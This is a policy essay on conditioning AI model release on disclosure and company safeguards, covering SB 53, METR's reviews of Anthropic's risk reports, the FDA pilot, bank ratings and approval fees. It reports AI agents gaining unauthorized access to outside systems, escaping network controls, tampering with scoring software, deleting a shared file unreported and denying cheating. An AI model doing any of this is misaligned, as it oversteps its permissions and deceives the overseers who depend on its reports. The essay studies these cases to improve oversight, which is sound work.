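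The earlier version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), though developers would not have needed a regulator's approval. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluations from the New York and California bills before they became law. Illinois has since made such evaluations compulsory in a similar law, S.B. 315.

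### Trust and verification

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53's general approach. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence sooner. Companies choose their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the results. Government bodies then check those disclosures.

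Verification is less developed than disclosure. *Trust but Verify* calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports the second recommendation. California must also decide how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The writers know the subject well, but two now have a stake in it. One has since joined Anthropic, and another works at the California agency that receives the incident reports.

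### From a duty to a precondition

SB 53 already links disclosure to release by making the transparency report due by the day the model comes out. But a developer that misses this deadline risks only a fine, and the model can stay on the market. If disclosure were a precondition, the model could not come out until the regulator had confirmed that the developer's report was complete.

Making release depend on transparency would change a company's incentives considerably. Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a year to a company's revenue. Each day of delay would then cost about $2.7 million, which is more than SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. The company might accept the fine to avoid publishing an embarrassing test result, but it would be much less willing to delay the model for a month.

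A disclosure condition would not by itself let the regulator refuse a dangerous model. Suppose a developer must report how often its model gives useful help with biological weapons, and it truthfully reports 40 percent. The developer has met the condition, so the regulator must allow the release unless another rule lets it refuse. The condition would still give officials time to warn the public or use emergency powers before the model was released.

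A hostile agency could also turn the completeness check into a hidden veto by repeatedly returning the form with new questions. To prevent this, the law could list every required item and let the developer release the model if the agency doesn't identify a missing item within, say, 15 days. Automatic permission is less dangerous here than in a full safety review, because the agency isn't deciding whether the model is safe.

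Incident reporting is harder to require before release, because many incidents happen afterward. The regulator could require a full account of incidents involving a company's earlier models before approving the next one, or it could make prompt reporting a condition of provisional approval.

### Whether approval creates knowledge

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that approval makes companies produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist. It cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Drug companies had to produce evidence to enter the market, and the FDA turned much of it into public documents. The institute thinks regulators have the most power before a product enters the market, because large technology companies can treat later fines as an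 ordinary expense.

The history supports a duty to investigate more than a duty to disclose. Companies ran drug trials because the FDA wanted evidence that their products worked, not just whatever they already knew. A rule that only makes developers disclose what they already know could discourage research, since they may have to publish any worrying results. SB 53 has this weakness. A release condition could avoid it by listing tests that every developer must run.

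Preparing records for outside evaluators can lead a company to discover incidents it had missed, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, it found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth case dating from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

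Anthropic might never have found the fourth case if it hadn't been preparing records for someone else. But it was sharing them voluntarily, and no release depended on the outcome. The episode is therefore better evidence for outside review than for a veto over release. A veto would matter most for companies that would not agree to outside review.

The institute also recognizes that its argument fits particular applications better than general-purpose models, whose possible harms are hard to list in advance. Approval would probably reveal a lot about dangers for which tests already exist, such as help with cyberattacks, and much less about others. For general-purpose models, the institute wants at least clear documentation of the models and their training data.

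### Transparency scores

Most companies disclose far less than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores 13 companies from 0 to 100 on how much they reveal about their models and how they build and distribute them. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, those two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks.

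The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline, because the 2025 edition used some new criteria and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The range of scores is more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though companies that sell mainly to other businesses, as IBM does, generally scored much higher. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. The researchers think large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

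A release condition would supply that reason, but the index's total score would make a poor pass mark. The total includes subjects such as environmental impact, which matter but don't help a regulator judge whether a model might assist in an attack. A developer could also make up for missing safety results with good disclosure elsewhere. The regulator should require each item it needs instead of a minimum total. The scores also predate SB 53, so they can't show whether the law has made companies more open.

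### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report*, a 186-page document covering February to July. The company rated the risk of catastrophe as low for misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Other claims are that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

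METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

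A regulator deciding on the next model needs to know the reason for a conclusion of "low" as much as the conclusion itself. If Anthropic's training and monitoring had made the July models safe, the same methods might work on a more capable successor. But if the models were safe because they couldn't do enough damage, the argument gets weaker with each improvement.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples the company had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have found gaps in the argument, but couldn't have known that the missing examples suggested weaker monitoring.

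The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could not find problems that the company had left out of both versions. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the public never hears about a review that a company blocks, so it can't tell whether published reviews are typical.

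### Public and confidential disclosure

Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to a Japanese news site (Akinai, 2026), it announced in October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. In November, METR published two assessments of automated AI research at Anthropic that drew on extensive private data.

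The public saw little of that data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

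*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

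These reviews suggest that neither public nor confidential disclosure is enough on its own. Companies choose which examples to publish, and the public has to rely on the reviewer's judgment of confidential evidence. A release condition could require both kinds of disclosure. The regulator or auditor would see everything relevant, then publish its conclusion, describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and say whether the conclusion depended on that evidence. SB 53 already requires some of this. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full versions for five years.

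### Disclosure is not safety

If transparency is the only condition of release, a developer can still release a dangerous model by describing it honestly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nonetheless defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

This defense works only if the commitments are demanding. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticized Anthropic for adopting a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. He thinks nothing in the framework binds how the company deploys models internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Even if Amodei is right, a law that punishes companies for breaking promises they write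 themselves gives them a reason to promise less. Legislators could specify what the frameworks must contain at a minimum, but this would bring back some of the detailed rules that a transparency law is supposed to avoid.

### The penalty on candor

Companies that disclose problems can look worse than companies that keep quiet about the same problems. In its August report, Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. He notes that Anthropic didn't have to reveal these things, and worries about what else might be missing.

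In theory, companies should disclose their models' flaws without being required to, because the public will think worse of those that stay silent. Suppose three companies have 2, 5 and 8 serious flaws, and the public assumes that a silent company has the average number, 5. The company with 2 flaws gains by disclosing. The average for the other two is then 6.5, so the company with 5 discloses too, and everyone can infer that the last one has 8. But this works only if the public knows that every company has looked for flaws and that none can lie about the results. Otherwise, a company may be silent just because it hasn't looked.

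The same problem affects companies that do report. Suppose company A searches 1 million transcripts and finds four incidents. Company B's models cause incidents at the same rate, but it searches only 50,000 transcripts. Company B has about an 82 percent chance of finding none, and if it found none, it would look safer than A because it searched less.

A regulator can reduce this penalty by requiring every developer to answer the same questions and carry out a minimum search before release. Developers would have to report what they found, how many transcripts they searched and how they searched them. The regulator could also treat a problem more leniently if the company reported it promptly than if someone else discovered it. Some of the penalty would remain, because a headline about four incidents is unlikely to include the size of the search.

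### Attackers and rivals

Some details would help attackers if published before the developer fixes the problem, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards or the news that a classifier isn't working. The developer could tell the regulator immediately and the public after the repair. A deadline for the public notice would prevent the developer from using an unfinished repair to delay it indefinitely.

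Protecting information from rivals is harder to judge. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions may be sound, since publishing research methods could speed up a risky race. But the redactions also protect its commercial advantage, so Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of them. An auditor could review each redaction and reject any that aren't justified. Officials are also tempted to withhold too much, as the federal government's secret review framework shows.

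Collecting every developer's secrets in one government office would also create an attractive target for spies. The regulator could leave the most sensitive records with the companies and send inspectors to read them there. METR's staff already work in a similar way, using hardware and office space that Anthropic provides.

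## Firm-level safeguards as a condition of release

Inspectors can leave secret records with a company only if the company can protect them. The company also needs to protect the model's weights, because a model that passed every test before release could still do great harm if thieves copied it and removed its safeguards. A regulator might therefore want to judge the company as well as the model.

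### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers and not to particular models or uses. Their argument has four premises:

1. The properties of a model are a bad way to decide what the law covers. Most proposals use training compute, but in 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding because it had learned to reason at length before answering. It would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed that year. A law that applied only to models with dangerous traits would be worse, because developers would have a reason not to look for those traits.
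2. Rules about uses miss the worst dangers and burden harmless activity. The users of a model usually can't tell whether it learned to deceive people during training. But under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk management plan, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.
3. Some serious risks don't come from any single model. A foreign state could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor models. Two models can also be more dangerous together, for example if one is a highly capable agent and the other is weaker but knows secret details about making biological weapons.
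4. Companies change more slowly than models. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and legislators can follow their spending more easily than their technical methods.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because its maker gets careless, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky. A model that a company runs on its own servers is like the bank's product, since its safety depends on monitoring that the company could cut back at any time. The comparison doesn't work as well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company's later conduct hardly affects it.

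Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, a trigger that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. This would exempt small startups but still cover a large company that got strong results from small models. But a spending trigger can become outdated, just as a compute threshold can. If costs fell as fast as compute does in the estimate Salvador cites, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years, and a new company could build it without coming under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this.

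A developer might also divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. One reply is that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, any attempt would be obvious. This is convincing for subsidiaries, but partnerships are harder. If one company pays for the data centers and another does the research, lawmakers have to decide whose spending counts.

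None of this shows that a regulator should approve releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but don't endorse a particular set. Their argument also fits disclosure better than approval, because a company can report major new capabilities every few months without anyone deciding whether they belong to a new model. If each release needs permission, the law must again define what counts as a new model, which brings back the problems with fine-tuning and small updates.

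### Two ways to link company status to release

Regulators could avoid having to define what counts as a new model by licensing the company instead. A developer would need the required safeguards to get a license, and without one it could not release any models. Once licensed, it could release any model it liked until the license expired. But if one of those models was dangerous, the regulator could respond only by suspending the license, a severe measure.

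The other way is to review every model but give companies with good safeguards a lighter review. If a full review took 60 days and a lighter one took 20, companies would have a reason to qualify, because they could release each model 40 days sooner. Losing the status would slow a company down without stopping its business, so the regulator could withdraw it for moderate failures. However, a lighter review could miss dangerous models that a full review would catch.

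A regulator could require a few safeguards for any release and give a lighter review to companies that have the rest. Security should be one of the required safeguards, because good behavior in tests doesn't reduce the harm a model can do after someone steals and modifies it.

### What to require, and how to check it

| Safeguard | Possible condition | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Protection that matches the model's capabilities | Hired attackers try to steal a dummy file stored in the same way as the weights |
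| Internal controls | Monitoring of models in training and internal use, with the power to stop them | Staged violations, timed from the first forbidden action to the shutdown |
| Incident reporting | Reports to the regulator within a fixed time | Inspectors search a sample of logs for incidents the company didn't report |
| Protected whistleblowing | A channel to the regulator for all staff and contractors | Confidential interviews, and a review of what happened to people who complained |
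| Independent audit | A yearly audit with access to staff and records | The regulator repeats part of the audit |
| Board oversight | A committee with the power to delay a release | Minutes, and examples of decisions the committee changed |

The regulator could use the five security levels for model weights that the research institute RAND proposed in 2024. The lowest level protects against amateurs and the highest against top-priority operations by the most capable states. A model that could help design a biological weapon would need a higher level than one that could only write convincing spam.

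A company can pass a security assessment and still be vulnerable to attack. The American retailer Target passed an assessment under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, attackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its systems. This is a reason to test a company's defenses by attacking them, as well as checking them against a list, and to repeat the attack when the systems change. One case doesn't show that such assessments are useless, since companies without them may do worse.

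The federal government already expects companies to report some incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A release condition would make the penalty clearer, because a company that hid an incident would have to wait for its next approval.

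Whistleblowers can reveal problems that a company's formal reports leave out. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. Reporting only to the company's own managers might not have helped. The condition should therefore let staff report directly to the regulator and cover more of them than SB 53 does.

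Outside auditors are starting to work inside AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. A regulator could adopt similar rules for required audits, though it would have to decide whether companies should choose their own auditors.

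Board oversight is the easiest of these safeguards to fake. A company can set up a committee quickly, and minutes of its discussions don't show that anyone was willing to say no. A committee that has never delayed a release may have had no reason to, so the regulator could ask it to explain in writing why it let the last few releases go ahead, and compare its reasons with what the company's safety staff recommended.

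### The White House accord

Six companies have promised the White House many of these safeguards. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection:

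- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers deals specifically with whistleblowers or the theft of weights. The accord also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the White House then published. A regulator that wanted to turn them into release conditions would need more from the companies in every case:

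| Deadline | Commitment | What a release condition could require instead |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Evidence that the team detects violations |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A completed audit |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | Controls that work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | One minimum standard for all the companies |
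| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | A decision by the committee on each release |

The last commitment is weakly worded. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who doesn't report until 2028.

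The accord is voluntary and doesn't govern release. Trump called it "morally binding," but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. A company could miss all five deadlines and still release a new model. The accord could still help a future regulator, because the first audits would show which controls outsiders can check and how long the checks take. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described them as a start.

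### OpenAI's internal reviews

OpenAI has its own, more demanding process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company must review both the model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access. Before internal deployment, when staff can use a model outside the research sandbox, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. Once deployed internally, the model may have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before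 external deployment, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes a system card, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

A release condition alone wouldn't cover the second stage, even though a model with access to the source code of OpenAI's own systems could do serious damage before any customer used it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Salvador's approval before training would serve a similar purpose, but an outside board would decide.

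OpenAI makes all of its safeguard decisions internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Those leaders also run a business that gains from an early release. A regulator could keep the three stages but require the leaders to notify it and wait for its answer whenever they overrule the advisory group.

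The regulator should time a company's whole response to an incident, not only the final shutdown. On September 20, an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds covers only the last step, and a company with a fast switch could still take hours to decide to use it.

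### The FDA's precertification pilot

In 2017 the FDA started a pilot for precertifying companies that make software to diagnose or treat disease. Such software can count as a medical device, but developers update it much more often than manufacturers redesign hardware such as pacemakers. The agency planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture." A company that passed could have sold its lower-risk software without prior review and received a faster review for the rest. It would then have monitored how its products performed in use and shared the data with the agency.

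The nine participants were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They included startups and large corporations, so the FDA could see whether one set of principles would suit very different companies. In October 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned whether the agency had the legal authority for the program and how it would measure excellence.

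The pilot ended in September 2022, and in its final report the FDA attributed many of the difficulties to the law. Congress had told the agency to review devices, so it had to run the pilot through an existing procedure for new types of low- and moderate-risk device, which left few products to test. The agency also couldn't make participants provide information that the law didn't already require. It concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

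The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether good companies make safe products. It does show that an AI regulator would need explicit power to judge companies and demand their records. The FDA's plan to compare the new process with its ordinary review of the same products is also worth copying. An AI regulator could put 30 models through both a full and a lighter review, with separate teams that didn't see each other's results. If the lighter review missed several serious problems that the full one found, the regulator would know not to rely on it yet.

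"Proactive culture" would be especially hard to judge in an AI company. Staff can learn to give the right answers about safety in interviews, and a company that talks constantly about risk may still cut corners before a launch. The regulator would do better to look at what the company did when safety conflicted with profit, such as whether it delayed a model after a bad test result.

### The "well managed" rating for banks

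American banking law has made permission depend on a company's condition for much longer. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a bank's parent company may move into a wider range of financial activities, such as underwriting insurance, only if it and its banks are well capitalized and "well managed." If the company stops meeting these conditions, it must agree with the Federal Reserve on how to fix the problem, and it faces limits on expansion until the problem is fixed. If the fix takes longer than 180 days, the Fed can make the company sell its banks or give up the wider activities.

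These penalties suit a lighter-review system well because the company can continue its ordinary business while it fixes the problems, but faces more pressure if it doesn't finish. An AI company that lost its status could likewise keep its existing models on the market but face a full review for each new one.

For the largest companies, the Fed separately rates capital, liquidity (whether they can meet their cash needs), and governance and controls. Each rating has four grades, two of them passing. A company with a single failing grade used to lose its "well managed" status. In November 2025 the Fed relaxed this rule, and a company can now keep the status with one failing grade, provided it isn't the lowest grade. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had complained that two-thirds of these large institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, even though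 most met expectations for capital and liquidity. Governor Michael Barr opposed the change.

Silicon Valley Bank is a good test of the two rules. In August 2022, about seven months before the bank failed, the Fed gave its parent company a failing grade for governance and controls and passing grades for capital and liquidity. The company therefore didn't count as well managed under the old rule, but it would have under the new one. The old rule correctly identified a weak company, although this didn't save the bank.

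Bowman's complaint still has some force, because a rating that two-thirds of companies fail doesn't help a regulator decide which of them needs attention first. But a relaxed rule would be riskier for AI, where one missing safeguard can make the others ineffective. Excellent board oversight, for example, doesn't compensate for model weights that a criminal group can steal. An AI regulator should therefore set a separate pass mark for each essential safeguard, so that strength in one can't make up for failure in another.

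The revision also shows that a rule change alone can change a company's status. A bank that failed in one area in October 2025 could count as well managed under the new rule without fixing anything. If an AI regulator gave lighter reviews to companies with a certain status, a change in the rating rule would quietly change how carefully it examined their models.

### From a good company to a safe model

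A regulator that gives companies with good safeguards a lighter review is assuming that their models are safer. How much safer they must be depends on what the lighter review misses. Suppose a full review misses 20 percent of dangerous models and a lighter one misses 50 percent. Companies given the lighter review would then release dangerous models at a higher rate per application than other companies, unless the models they submitted were dangerous at most 40 percent as often (0.2 ÷ 0.5).

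If 9 percent of other companies' models were dangerous, for example, a full review of 1,000 of them would miss 18 dangerous ones. A lighter review of 1,000 models from the favored companies would miss 15 if 3 percent were dangerous, but 30 if 6 percent were.

Recent tests suggest that models from the same company can differ far more than this. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the software that scores their work. The tracker shows that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a third Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent.

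The test covers 25 scenarios, and the agents repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. If Google's status alone decided the level of review, a model that cheated in 8 percent of runs and one that cheated in 63 percent would get the same review.

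Some of the gap may reflect progress, since the version numbers suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash came before Gemini 4. Google also uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models, which may get less careful training. Either explanation would be a problem for company status, because a company could earn that status with its best model and then use it to release a worse one.

The company does matter, however. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In earlier cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. But the rates differed by company. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives 11.4 to 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models and 7.8 to 9.1 percent for two Anthropic models.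 The institute thought that cheating depended heavily on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on the model's capability. Companies choose those techniques and may use the same ones for several models.

But these differences are too small to justify much lighter reviews. Anthropic's average in the British tests was about two-thirds of OpenAI's, while the example above requires 40 percent or less. A regulator that ranked the companies in July would also have had to reverse its ranking in December. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 4.1 percent for two Anthropic models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The two sets of tests used different models and tasks, so both results could be right.

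Cheating on ordinary tasks is also only one sign of danger. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a sign of worse behavior when more is at stake. That is plausible, but a model that cheats at programming may be unable to cause a catastrophe, and a very honest model could still help a user make a weapon.

The best reply to this objection is that firm-level safeguards don't need to make every model safe. A company that monitors its agents closely could notice that one cheats in 63 percent of runs, limit what it can do and retrain it. Gray Swan's cheating rate doesn't measure how quickly a developer finds and fixes such a problem. A company's safeguards are better evidence of how well it will respond to a bad model than of whether it will build one. This supports requiring safeguards in addition to tests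 of the model, and skipping the tests only when the model can't do much harm before the company responds.

The regulator could also make the lighter review depend on the model's own results. Every model would take a short set of the most important tests, and any that did much worse than the company's earlier models would go to full review. Google might keep its company status under this rule, but a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash would not get the lighter review.

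### Commitments that change

A company's status can also go out of date because companies revise their promises. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

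The argument is reasonable, but it would create a problem for a regulator. A regulator that rated companies in January 2026 might have given Anthropic credit for the pledge, and the rating would have been wrong by March. Yet Anthropic's weights were no easier to steal in March, and its monitoring was not necessarily worse. The change affected what the company would do in a future emergency, and promises of that kind are the hardest to test in advance.

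One solution is to base a company's status mainly on practices that inspectors have recently checked, and to give little credit for promises. If a promise is important enough to affect release, the law should require it of every covered company. This would also address Anthropic's concern about pausing alone, at least among companies under the same law, though foreign developers could still continue.

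Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document about legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. Its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A regulator that relied only on the governance framework might not notice if OpenAI dropped one of these practices.

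Companies would promise less if the law held them to every promise. The regulator could instead require a company to give notice, say 60 days, before weakening any safeguard that had helped it qualify for lighter review. The company could still make the change, but its next model would get a full review unless the company showed that the replacement safeguard worked at least as well. If it made the change without notice, it would immediately lose its eligibility for lighter review.

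## The argument that release conditions reward safer developers

A lighter review is one possible reward for good safeguards. According to a broader argument, approval itself would be a reward, because safer developers would win it more often or more cheaply than their rivals. The argument has five premises:

1. Early release is valuable. If a company can earn almost as much by releasing late, or by using the model only internally, a refusal costs it little and gives it no reason to change.
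2. Safer developers can meet the conditions at lower cost. Otherwise the rule favors whoever is best at passing, which may only mean the company with the most money and lawyers.
3. The regulator can tell who meets the conditions. If it can't, approval is close to a lottery, and careless companies win as often as careful ones.
4. The reward exceeds the cost of safety. If it doesn't, even a careful company will skip the safeguards and take its chances, or stay out of the market.
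5. Rivals cannot escape the rule. If they can, a company that complies may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

If the premise about lower costs is false and the other four hold, release conditions can still make models safer, but they won't favor the developers who were safer to begin with.

### When safeguards pay for themselves

A company will add safeguards if they raise its chance of approval by enough. Let *a* be its chance of approval with the safeguards and *b* its chance without them. If release is worth *V* and the safeguards cost *c*, the company gains by adding them when

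(*a* − *b*) × *V* > *c*

Suppose release is worth 100, and the regulator approves 90 percent of models with safeguards and 30 percent of those without. The safeguards then add 60 to what a company can expect to earn. A careful company, which already has the right staff and methods, can install them for 20, so it does. A careless company would have to spend 70, so it doesn't. Changing the value of release or the regulator's accuracy changes the result:

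| Value of release | Approval with and without safeguards | Gain from safeguards | Careful company (cost 20) | Careless company (cost 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% and 30% | 60 | Invests | Doesn't invest |
| 200 | 90% and 30% | 120 | Invests | Invests |
| 100 | 70% and 55% | 15 | Doesn't invest | Doesn't invest |
| 200 | 70% and 55% | 30 | Invests | Doesn't invest |

The same rule can therefore separate careful companies from careless ones, make all of them safer, or have no effect. The regulator can improve its tests but has little control over how much a release is worth. If AI products become more profitable, a rule that used to separate companies may start to make all of them invest in safety. That is better for the public, though the careful company then gains only from its lower costs.

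When the rule does distinguish careful companies from careless ones, it reverses the careful company's disadvantage. Without a rule, the careless company releases its model and earns 100, while a careful company that adds the safeguards anyway earns 80. Under the rule in the first row, the careful company can expect to earn 70 and the careless one 30. But the careful company can expect 10 less than it would earn without the rule, so it might oppose the rule even though it would be ahead of its rival.

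### Fees and checklists

In the first row, the careless company still has a 30 percent chance of getting an unsafe model approved, and because applying costs nothing, it will apply. A nonrefundable fee of 35 would give the careless company an expected loss and still leave the careful company with an expected profit of 35.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a bet can keep every noncompliant company out of the market and every compliant one in. A company pays a fee for a license whose value depends on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. If the fee is *C* and the license is worth at most *R*, a noncompliant model must have at most a *C*/*R* chance of passing, and a compliant model must have a higher chance. In one experiment, the fee was 15 and the maximum was 250, so the threshold was 6 percent. The experiment compared two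 image classifiers that told waterbirds from landbirds. One often relied on the picture's background, which the rule forbade, and never earned back its fee. The other relied on the background less, and its license reached the maximum value.

Fees become very large when tests are poor. If a release is worth $1 billion and an unsafe model has a 30 percent chance of approval, the fee has to be at least $300 million. With a 3 percent chance, $30 million is enough.

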